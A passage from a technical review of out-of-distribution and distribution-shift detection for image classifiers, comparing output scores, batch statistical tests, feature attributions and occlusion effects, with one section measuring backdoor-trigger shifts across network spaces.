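- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU functions, as well as average and max pooling, but not the attention layers of a vision transformer.
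- No two classes may have identical rows of *V* in any region. If they did, the gap between them would stop growing there. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway.
- The result holds for almost every direction *x*. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit.

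Images don't meet the last condition because pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. To see whether the problem still arises, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

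They conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. This is true of scores that treat high confidence as normal, even after temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides all the logits by a constant. But a score could also flag unusually large logits. In the earlier example with 500 coordinates, the distance from the logit to its usual values detected shift B almost perfectly. Low confidence failed there, and energy would have failed too, because both treat larger logits as more normal.

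Some classifiers avoid overconfidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training point *x<sub>i</sub>* contributes to the logits in proportion to exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *x<sub>i</sub>*‖²), where *γ* sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. Far from every training point, all the logits approach zero, so the network assigns nearly equal probability to each class.

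Training can also lower a ReLU network's confidence in chosen regions of input space. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version with the highest confidence, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability there. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981 without reducing accuracy. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, barely changed (0.856 before and 0.852 after). The retrained network still reached 99.9% confidence on noise that was scaled up enough, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

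Real images can replace the noise. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a large collection of unrelated web images, which reduced its average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in a similar way, to give uncertain predictions on outside images. It became better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or quality fell by more than 10%. This method may therefore not suit an engineer who wants the network to keep working under covariate shift.

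### Which label, or no label at all

A network can be unsure which label is correct, and it can also be unsure whether any of its labels applies. The probability that an input *x* is in-distribution and belongs to class *k* is a product:

$$p(k, \text{ID}\,|\,x) = p(k\,|\,x, \text{ID})\; p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$$

The softmax estimates the probability of each label assuming that the input is in-distribution, but not the probability that the input is in-distribution. Ordinary training gives no information about the latter, because every training input is in-distribution. A classifier of dog breeds might assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two similar breeds for an ambiguous but in-distribution photograph. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks might assign a 0.97 probability of "truck" to a photograph of a dog, which is out-of-distribution.

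Li and colleagues argue that output scores indicate which label applies, but the user needs to know whether any label does. They found both false alarms and missed detections in practice. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so more than one label is valid. Networks are much less certain about these pictures than about others, even though both come from the training distribution. When the researchers compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. This subset is deliberately hard, but a deployed system would receive such pictures too.

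Raw logits should help with ambiguous inputs. According to *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), which introduced the maximum logit as a baseline for large numbers of classes, the softmax spreads probability among visually similar classes. If the classes are two similar breeds and a teapot, a picture of one of the breeds with logits (12, 12, 0) gets a maximum probability of 0.5, while an unfamiliar object with logits (5, 0, 0) gets 0.99. Only the maximum logit, 12 against 5, ranks the two correctly. The AUROC of about 0.6 suggests that real networks rarely separate the two cases this clearly.

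Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. Researchers usually treat every ImageNet validation picture as in-distribution, but some of the labels are wrong. If a picture shows none of the thousand classes and a detector flags it, an ordinary benchmark counts that as a false alarm. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects pictures with verified label errors and uses them as OOD inputs close to the known classes.

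The opposite error, high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, is harder to justify. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet made a similar error on the "striped" class from the Textures collection, where all the output scores tested performed close to chance.

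A broader test covered 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet and three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The maximum probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%. Larger networks did better but still missed many OOD inputs. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum probability had an FPR95 of 83.2% with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14.

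An ensemble adds a different signal, since the predictions of networks trained on the same data may match on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited ID data the disagreement would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. They tested a related method, which puts a probability distribution over the last layer's weights, on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore not the same as the probability of being OOD, but an ensemble can still be useful when training data are limited.

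### Better scores from the same logits

Li and colleagues describe simple output scores as highly competitive, so a high error rate alone is not a reason to prefer another space. Newer methods also extract more information from the logits without changing the network.

Liang and colleagues noticed that ID inputs tend to have one high logit and low values elsewhere, while OOD inputs have flatter logits. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits from largest to smallest and averages the gaps between the first and the next *N* − 1:

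$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

A small LogitGap suggests that an input is out of distribution. Using only the *N* highest logits reduces noise, and values of *N* between 20% and 50% of the number of classes worked well. Liang and colleagues criticise the softmax for ignoring the absolute size of the logits, but LogitGap also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. With *N* = 3, the gap between the highest logit and the mean of the other two is 3.5 for both (10, 8, 5) and (4, 2, −1). LogitGap's advantage is that it keeps growing where the maximum probability levels off near 1.

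One test of LogitGap used CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class, and the similarities serve as logits. With the ImageNet classes as ID and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD collection, LogitGap had an AUROC of 0.803 and an FPR95 of 75.4%, compared with 0.783 and 81.0% for the maximum probability. LogitGap therefore ranks the images better, but at the usual threshold it still accepts about three-quarters of the OOD images.

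On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 34.9% for LogitGap, 37.2% for the maximum probability, which is the oldest output score, and 38.1% for the Mahalanobis distance, a well-known hidden-layer score. Although its average was slightly worse, the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than the maximum probability on textures. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap has a lower FPR than the maximum probability if the softmax first divides the logits by more than 2(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes. This threshold is 1,998 for ImageNet. The proof has little relevance to ordinary use, because dividing by that much would make a class whose logit is 20 higher than another's only 1% more probable.

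Shijo and colleagues select which logits to use separately for each network. Their method, ATLI, ranks each image's logits by size and checks how well the logit at each rank separates training images from artificial OOD inputs. Half of these inputs are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and the other half are unusual activation vectors in the last hidden layer. ATLI keeps the best 10% of ranks, decides for each whether a high value indicates an ID or OOD input, and adds their average to the maximum logit. On Eva, a vision transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ID from OOD images about as well as the largest did, while the 2nd and 350th overlapped heavily. The lowest logits are therefore not always noise, although they seemed to be for CLIP.

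The table gives averages over six ImageNet networks and six OOD collections. ViM is the score from the previous section that combines the residual with the logits.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.821 | 58.3% |
| Maximum logit | 0.819 | 54.5% |
| Energy | 0.807 | 56.4% |
| GEN | 0.853 | 50.5% |
| ViM | 0.867 | 52.4% |
| ATLI | 0.869 | 47.8% |

ATLI matches ViM in AUROC and has a lower FPR95, even though it uses only logits after setup. The setup needs as few as 1,000 training images but depends on the artificial OOD inputs. With only the unusual activation vectors, average FPR95 rose to 59.3%, which is worse than with the plain maximum probability.

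In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), output scores also performed the most consistently across architectures. Scores based on hidden features had the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers.

Output-based detectors work less well on tasks other than classification. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict patients' survival from medical scans. In-distribution (ID) scans produced strongly negative logits, and OOD scans produced less negative ones. The energy score therefore rated OOD scans as more in-distribution than ID scans under most of the shifts tested, such as changes in slice thickness or X-ray tube current.

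### Inputs near a decision boundary

Confidence is low when the two largest logits are close together, meaning the input is near the boundary between two classes. Output scores are therefore best at detecting shifts that move inputs towards a boundary, as shift C did in the example with 500 coordinates. Damage that removes the evidence for the correct class can have the same effect, as can an unfamiliar object that shares features with several known ones.

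Liang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from three image collections that show familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms. They used LogitGap on a version of CLIP adapted with one picture per class. The AUROC was 0.80 on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that an earlier network misclassified, 0.71 on artistic versions of the classes, and 0.68 on sketches. The misclassified photographs were easier to detect than the pictures in a very different style. But the collections differ in other ways, and the researchers did not measure how close the images were to a boundary.

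Nearness to a boundary may also explain why Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found logit scores, especially energy and the maximum logit, strongest for near-OOD images on VGG-13. These images are likely to share features with more than one class. More distant images need not lie near any boundary, so the model can still be confident about them.

Whether a missed shift matters depends on its kind. A covariate shift that leaves the outputs unchanged does not reduce accuracy, so an alarm would mainly alert the operator to a change in the camera or the weather. But when an input from an unfamiliar class produces ordinary outputs, the model mislabels it, and the error cannot be detected from those outputs.

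Li and colleagues add that designers deliberately make a network's predictions insensitive to harmless changes, for example by training it on shifted and distorted copies of images. Blur will therefore tend to be harder to detect from the outputs of a network that handles blurred photographs better. The same problem affects tests on whole batches of softmax vectors and the use of a language model's next-token probabilities as a measure of confidence.

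## Testing batches of data in different spaces

Some shifts show up only in a whole batch of inputs, as when an eye clinic sees only women. Researchers have run batch tests on raw pixels, hidden features, outputs and explanations of the outputs. The best space depends on both the shift and the statistical test, and many comparisons between spaces change the test as well as the space.

### From two batches to one verdict

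*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. An analyst takes a source batch, held back from the training data, and a target batch, collected after the model is deployed. The analyst uses the same function to map both batches to a shorter representation, then compares the results with a two-sample test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution. The analyst raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

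The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a single number per image. For each value *z*, let *F<sub>p</sub>*(*z*) be the share of source images at or below *z*, and *F<sub>q</sub>*(*z*) the same share of target images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

Suppose five source images have the values 10, 12, 13, 15 and 18, and five target images have 14, 16, 19, 20 and 21. At *z* = 13, the share of values at or below *z* is 0.6 for the source and 0 for the target, a gap of 0.6. No other *z* gives a larger gap. With five images in each batch, chance alone produces a gap at least this large 36% of the time. With 50 images in each batch, it does so about once in 100 million.

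A representation with *K* numbers needs *K* such tests, and each can raise a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/*K*, but it makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 images per batch, a single KS test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.061. With the correction, at least one gap must reach 0.077 when testing the ten class probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 0.108 when testing the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

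Testing coordinates one by one also misses any change that affects only how they vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole vectors. It uses a similarity *κ*(*x*, *y*) that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the source batch, plus that within the target batch, minus twice the average similarity between the batches:

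$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa(x,x')} + \overline{\kappa(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(x,y)}$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two batches is the average similarity within the first batch plus the average within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the batches. If these averages are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the result is 0.15. To judge whether that is large, the analyst pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. MMD compares every image with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 target images for this reason.

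### The classifier as a shift detector

One of the tested representations comes from black-box shift detection, a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola published in 2018. It compares a classifier's predictions on the two batches and does not require access to the network's internals.

The method was designed for label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but the images within each class look the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of all patients. If 30% have it, it flags 31%, so a change in the disease rate shows up in the predictions. The change would not show up if the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate. In general, the confusion matrix, the table of how often each class receives each label, must be invertible so that different class mixes always produce different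 mixes of predictions.

This guarantee doesn't cover covariate shift, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the method worked well on many covariate shifts, especially with the full softmax vector instead of the predicted label. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 70% of all the shifts they simulated, and a test on the predicted labels detected 46%.

### Softmax outputs and autoencoder codes

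Their experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the target images with adversarial changes, with random noise of three strengths, or with rotations, shifts and zooms. They also removed images of one class and combined this with the geometric changes. Target batches had between 10 and 10,000 images.

The softmax outputs came from a ResNet-18. Other representations reduced each image to 32 numbers, using principal components, random projections, or an autoencoder with either trained or random weights. The autoencoders are separate networks, so their codes summarize the input and are not part of the classifier's latent space.

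The table gives the share of runs in which the best representation for each kind of test detected the shift. Each value covers 30 runs, one for each combination of two datasets, three proportions of altered images and five random splits.

| Shift | Softmax with KS, 10 images | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, 10 images | Softmax with KS, 1,000 images | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, 1,000 images |
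|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes | 13% | 3% | 83% | 40% |
| Large noise | 17% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, shift and zoom | 30% | 23% | 90% | 70% |
| Some or all of one class removed | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Small noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 7% |

It is tempting to conclude that outputs are best for adversarial changes and summaries of the input are best for noise. That would make sense, since an adversarial change is small in pixels but aims at the output, while heavy noise disturbs the whole image. But the columns differ in the test as well as the representation. Across all the simulated shifts, with 1,000 images, changing the test reverses the ranking:

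| Representation | KS tests | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 70% | 50% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 56% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 55% | 59% |
| Raw pixels | 54% | 55% |

Of six representations, softmax outputs work best with KS tests and worst with MMD. One likely reason is that most softmax probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. If the probability of a class falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 on every image, the old and new values don't overlap, so the KS statistic is 1, its maximum. But the distances between the softmax vectors hardly change, so MMD hardly changes either.

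Outputs still have some advantage over raw pixels in detecting adversarial changes when both are given the same test. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments and came close to the original detection rates. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on raw pixels never detected the adversarial changes, and MMD did so in only 7% of runs. Even if the KS tests on pixels had detected every adversarial batch of digits, their average detection rate over both datasets would be 50%, below the 83% for softmax outputs.

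### The same test on outputs and hidden features

A cleaner comparison keeps the test and the network fixed and changes only the space. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) does this with networks trained on ImageNet, applying KS tests and MMD to both the softmax outputs and the last hidden layer. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on weak adversarial changes, which lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and on ImageNet-O, which contains images of unfamiliar objects. AUROC here compares whole batches instead of single inputs.

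| Test | Adversarial, 1,000 images: softmax | Adversarial, 1,000 images: hidden layer | ImageNet-O, 10 images: softmax | ImageNet-O, 10 images: hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| MMD | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

With KS tests, the adversarial changes are clearest in the outputs and the unfamiliar objects are clearest in the hidden layer, so the best space depends on the shift as well as the test. With MMD, however, the hidden layer is better for both shifts. MMD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used only 1,000 reference images, while the KS tests used 49,000.

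These figures are rough, since they come from 15 random splits. ImageNet-O is also a hard case for tests on outputs, because it was built from images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence. With 100 or more images, KS tests detected it almost perfectly in both spaces.

An analyst can also turn any score for single inputs into a batch test by comparing the score's distribution in the two batches. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes KS tests on a version of the Mahalanobis score and on the entropy of an ensemble's predictions. This is simple, but the test keeps the score's weaknesses. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared only the highest class probability, the AUROC on ImageNet-O was 0.42 even with 1,000 images, whereas KS tests on all thousand probabilities reached 1.00.

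### Harmful and harmless shifts

A p-value measures how sure we can be that two batches differ, not how much the difference matters. With enough images, a test will flag changes that hardly affect the classifier. Zooming out lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 80.4% to 78.6%, yet KS tests on the softmax outputs perfectly separated shifted from unshifted batches of 1,000 images.

Rabanser and colleagues found a shift even between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

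To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, an analyst can use a second network, called a domain classifier. The analyst trains it on half of each batch to tell source images from target images. It then ranks the remaining images by how confidently it assigns them to the target batch. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the analyst checks how often the original classifier gets them right. If its accuracy on these images is much lower than on source data, the shift is probably harmful.

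Labeling only the images that look most shifted takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. In the experiments, labeling between a hundredth and a thousandth of the batch was enough to get a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the target data. But the images that look most shifted are not typical of the batch. If only a tenth of the images are altered, the classifier's accuracy on the top-ranked images could be very poor while its average accuracy over the batch is still acceptable. The check also needs someone who can label the images correctly, which is difficult if the shift involves unfamiliar classes or a diagnosis that takes a long time.

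Images from the COIL-100 collection, which shows 100 objects from all sides, provide a clear example of a harmless shift. The tests found a definite shift when the source images came from angles between 0° and 175° and the target images from 180° to 355°. They correctly found none when both batches mixed all angles. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones, so an operator would have gained nothing by no longer using it after the tests detected the shift.

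### Comparing explanations instead of outputs

Input tests can raise alarms about features that the model ignores, and output tests can miss changes that cancel out. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, test feature attributions instead. An attribution is the amount that one feature contributes to a particular prediction. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. The attributions for an input add up to the difference between its prediction and the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature *j* is its weight times its distance from its mean:

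$$S_j(x) = a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$$

In the paper's main example, the model is *f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *x*₂. In the training data, *x*₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and *x*₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap ranges.

| Quantity | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| *x*₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prediction, *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 to 3, mean 2 | 1 to 3, mean 2 |
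| Attribution of *x*₁, which is *x*₁ − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of *x*₂, which is *x*₂ − 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The predictions have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no test on the predictions can detect the shift, however large the batch. But the average attribution of *x*₁ has risen by 1 and that of *x*₂ has fallen by 1, so a test on the attributions detects the shift easily.

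A KS test on the raw features would detect this shift just as easily. The advantage over input tests appears when the shift is in a feature the model doesn't use. When Mougan and colleagues shifted such a feature by one standard deviation, the input test flagged the shift, but the distributions of the predictions and attributions stayed the same.

Attributions can also reveal a change in how features vary together. In another experiment, the target was the product of two standard normal features, whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, KS tests on the separate features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while KS tests on their attributions gave p-values below 10<sup>−147</sup>. The tests on the features missed the change because they examined each feature separately, and a test on whole input vectors could have found it too.

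The model and the input together determine the attributions, and the attributions determine the prediction. Attributions therefore carry at most as much information about a shift as the input and at least as much as the output. They are useful in practice because they remove variation that the model ignores while keeping the reasons for each prediction separate.

For practical use, Mougan and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the attributions of held-out data from those of new data. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot separate the two. Otherwise, its weights indicate which features are responsible for the difference. They tried this on a model trained on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, California differed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status.

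An alarm from this method still doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. In the example with swapped ranges, the model remains perfectly accurate if the correct answer is still *x*₁ + *x*₂. If the relation between features and labels changes while the features stay the same, the attributions also stay the same, so the method doesn't detect the change. Mougan and colleagues tested only tabular data and leave open whether attributions would be as useful for images or text.

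### Measuring one shift in all three spaces

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications*, compared how separable the same shift is in the input, a hidden layer and the output. Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison in their later paper on overlap. The exact overlap of two distributions, one minus their total variation distance, is hard to calculate, so they use an upper bound:

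$$\text{overlap} \le 1 - \frac{\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert}{2r} - \max_{\rho}\frac{r-\rho}{2r}\,\big|P(\lVert x\rVert\le\rho) - Q(\lVert x\rVert\le\rho)\big|$$

Here *r* is the length of the longest vector in either batch. The first subtracted term measures the distance between the two batches' means, and the second measures how much their distributions of vector lengths differ. Both terms can be computed from sample averages alone.

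The shifts were backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered images in the training data so that the network makes a chosen error whenever it sees the same alteration, called the trigger. The network is right on a share *p* of clean images and on almost none with the trigger, so its accuracy on a batch of triggered images is at most *p* times the overlap. For example, a network with 98% accuracy on clean images and an overlap of at most 0.4 is right on at most 39% of the batch. The researchers plotted this limit for each space. A lower limit means the shift is easier to detect in that space.

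| Images | Trigger | Space with the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Visible mark | Input |
| Faces | Sunglasses | Input |
| Traffic signs | Image filter | Hidden layer |
| ImageNet subset | Pattern too faint to see | Hidden layer |

No space was best for all four datasets, and the input space was the worst for the traffic signs and ImageNet. This fits the idea that a large local change is obvious in the pixels, while a subtle change can grow as it passes through the network.

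However, these limits are upper bounds on the overlap, so a low value proves that the distributions are well separated, but a high value may just mean that the bound is loose. The true overlap in the input can't be greater than in a hidden layer, because the layer cannot add information. The high values for the input on traffic signs and ImageNet therefore reflect what a simple measure of means and lengths can detect. The networks were also trained to react to these triggers, which makes a strong response in the hidden layer more likely than for a shift absent from training.

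### Monitoring a stream of data

A deployed classifier receives data continuously, so its operator has to choose how many inputs to collect before each test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) studies this choice for classifiers of aerial photographs, which could run on drones. Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of photographs and created a shift by switching to photographs of the same kinds of scene from other collections. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these other collections.

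On that shift, six scores for single images had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Tests on the last hidden layer with windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally worked better, and their detection rates rose with window size. One test was reliable with 16 images, while another usually missed the shift until the window was larger. These detection rates cover only shifted windows, so a test that raised too many false alarms would also have a high rate.

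Larger windows delay the alarm. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64, while each single-image score took less than 4 milliseconds to calculate. Almansour and Tonguz timed only the calculation, not the image collection, which will often take longer.

The calculation can also become slow when the reference set is large. Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduce the reference data to ten confidence thresholds, each exceeded by a known share of ID images. For each new window, they check whether fewer images than expected exceed each threshold. The check took about half a millisecond in a simulation with a million reference images, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests on the softmax outputs. It also had a higher average AUROC on ResNet-50 with windows of 50 images, at 0.95 compared with 0.87. But the method detects only drops in confidence, so it would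 miss a shift that makes the network more confident.

Repeated testing causes false alarms too. An operator who tests a fresh batch every day at the 0.05 level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if nothing changes. Real data also vary in harmless ways.

Pullu and colleagues tested for changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial yes-or-no label and changed its relation to the other columns partway through the table. They compared 50 successive blocks of rows with a fixed reference sample. Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on individual columns flagged every block, both before and after the change. Some columns held identification numbers, which differed between the reference sample and every later block. Stricter thresholds would not have helped, because the size of the KS statistic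 did not follow the size of the change.

MMD with a standard permutation test did little better, flagging 98.4% of the unchanged blocks. A faster approximation of MMD worked much better after the researchers set its threshold using blocks from before the change. For the stronger changes, it flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones, although the researchers had also used some of those unchanged blocks to set the threshold. When the change affected fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the approximation could not reliably distinguish changed blocks from unchanged ones, even with about 2.75 million rows per block.

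## Occlusions and foreign objects in images

One photograph with a foreign object in it rarely changes the result of a batch test, so detecting it requires a score for each image. The object is an occlusion if it hides part of what the network has to recognise, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs. A foreign object can also leave everything important visible, as a ruler beside a mole does.

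Occlusions and foreign objects look much the same in the input space, because both give some patch of pixels unfamiliar values, but they differ in later layers. Each of ResNet-18's last feature maps has 7 × 7 = 49 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the network averages each map into one number. Suppose one map responds to signs of malignancy. A mole fills 12 cells with a value of 2, and the other 37 cells hold 0, so the average is 24/49 = 0.49. If the logit for "malignant" exceeds the logit for "benign" by 8 times this average, the probability of malignancy is 0.98. The table shows what three foreign objects would do, ignoring the overlap between the areas that neighbouring cells respond to.

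| Picture | Share of pixels changed | Average of the map | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole alone | 0% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Plaster over half the mole | 12% | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Ruler in one background cell, no response | 2% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Ink in one background cell, response of 6 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The plaster lowers the network's confidence, the ruler leaves it unchanged and the ink raises it. An output score that flags low confidence can therefore detect only the plaster. The ruler may still show up in the hidden layer if another map responds to its straight lines, but averaging over the map's 49 cells reduces a change in one cell to a forty-ninth of its size.

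### How much occlusion harms recognition

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, compared occlusion with five other changes to photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, chairs and boats. They pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary test photographs but only 58.5% of the occluded ones, the largest drop of the six. Accuracy was 65.1% with unfamiliar surroundings, the second-largest drop, and 76.1% with unusual poses, the smallest. Occlusion was also the worst change for networks that locate objects. The mean average precision of one, Faster R-CNN, fell from 40.6% to 10.0%.

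The exception was NeMo, a network that estimates an object's orientation using an explicit model of its 3D shape. The paper gives two different accuracies for NeMo under occlusion, 62.2% and 50.8%, but both are higher than its 49.8% in unusual weather.

This ranking depends on how strong each change was. Hiding half of an object is a severe change, but hiding a tenth of it might do less harm than fog. Training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with other patterns, raised the classifier's accuracy on occluded photographs by only 1.3 percentage points.

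Some loss of accuracy under occlusion is unavoidable, because the hidden part may be what distinguishes one class from another. To estimate how much, *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with people on the same pictures. The pictures covered 23 classes and came from videos in which objects naturally block one another. Twenty people labelled 200 pictures each, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same pictures. They trained the networks for this task only on unoccluded pictures.

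| Share of the object hidden | People | Swin with Mixup | ResNet-50 | CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 67.9% |
| Up to 50% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.6% | 54.3% |
| More than 50% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 58.7% | 44.0% |

The best network was Swin, a vision transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. From the first row to the last, it lost 16.8 points and people lost 14.7, so most of its loss probably came from missing information. Each row covers only 184 pictures, so a gap of 2.8 points between Swin and people is about five pictures. CompositionalNet, designed to cope with occlusion, did worst on the occluded pictures.

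The occluder's shape also matters. Swin performed nearly as well as people when solid grey boxes hid much of the object, but much worse than people when grids or thin lines, like those of a fence, hid the same share. Swin processes a picture in patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that a large box fills whole patches, which the network can ignore, while thin lines corrupt nearly every patch.

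An occluder can also add misleading evidence. When boxes hid more than half of the object, ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, was correct on 57.4% of images with black boxes and 26.7% of those with zebra-print boxes. Swin's accuracy was nearly the same for both, at 78.5% and 76.2%. *OASIC* (2026) likewise found that vegetation and rubble hurt the performance of a model trained without occlusions more than smoke or plain grey patches did.

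Covering the area around an object can also reduce performance. Riaz and Smeaton (2025), in *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*, laid grids over images and reported a 68% drop in performance when the grids were outside the object, compared with 22% when they were inside it. They attribute the larger drop to disruption of the object's shape.

All these figures measure how often a network names the object correctly, not how well a detector finds the occlusion. A black box over half of a dog is easy to find in the pixels, even if the network still recognises the dog. A thin grid may be harder to detect from a network's outputs and cause more classification errors.

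### Artefacts that raise confidence

Output scores rely on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs make a network less confident. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on 250 photographs of moles with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound scans with annotations, using networks trained on images without either. They made a copy of each image, replacing the ruler or annotation by hand with pixels from elsewhere in the image and smoothing the edges. The original and the copy showed the same patient, so any difference in the network's output came from the artefact or possibly from the editing.

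Some artefacts raised the network's confidence to a level typical of ordinary images, possibly because a network learns to associate certain patterns of brightness with a disease and an artefact can resemble one by chance. The paper shows two photographs as examples but does not report how often this occurs. The AUROC of 0.49 mentioned earlier, for the highest class probability on moles with rulers, suggests that confidence was generally no lower with a ruler than without.

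For out-of-distribution detection on the annotated ultrasound scans, a ResNet-18's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.56, and the Mahalanobis score from an early layer had 0.77. Hidden-layer scores tend to do worse at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones, and on that task the class probability had an AUROC of 0.66 and the Mahalanobis score had 0.53.

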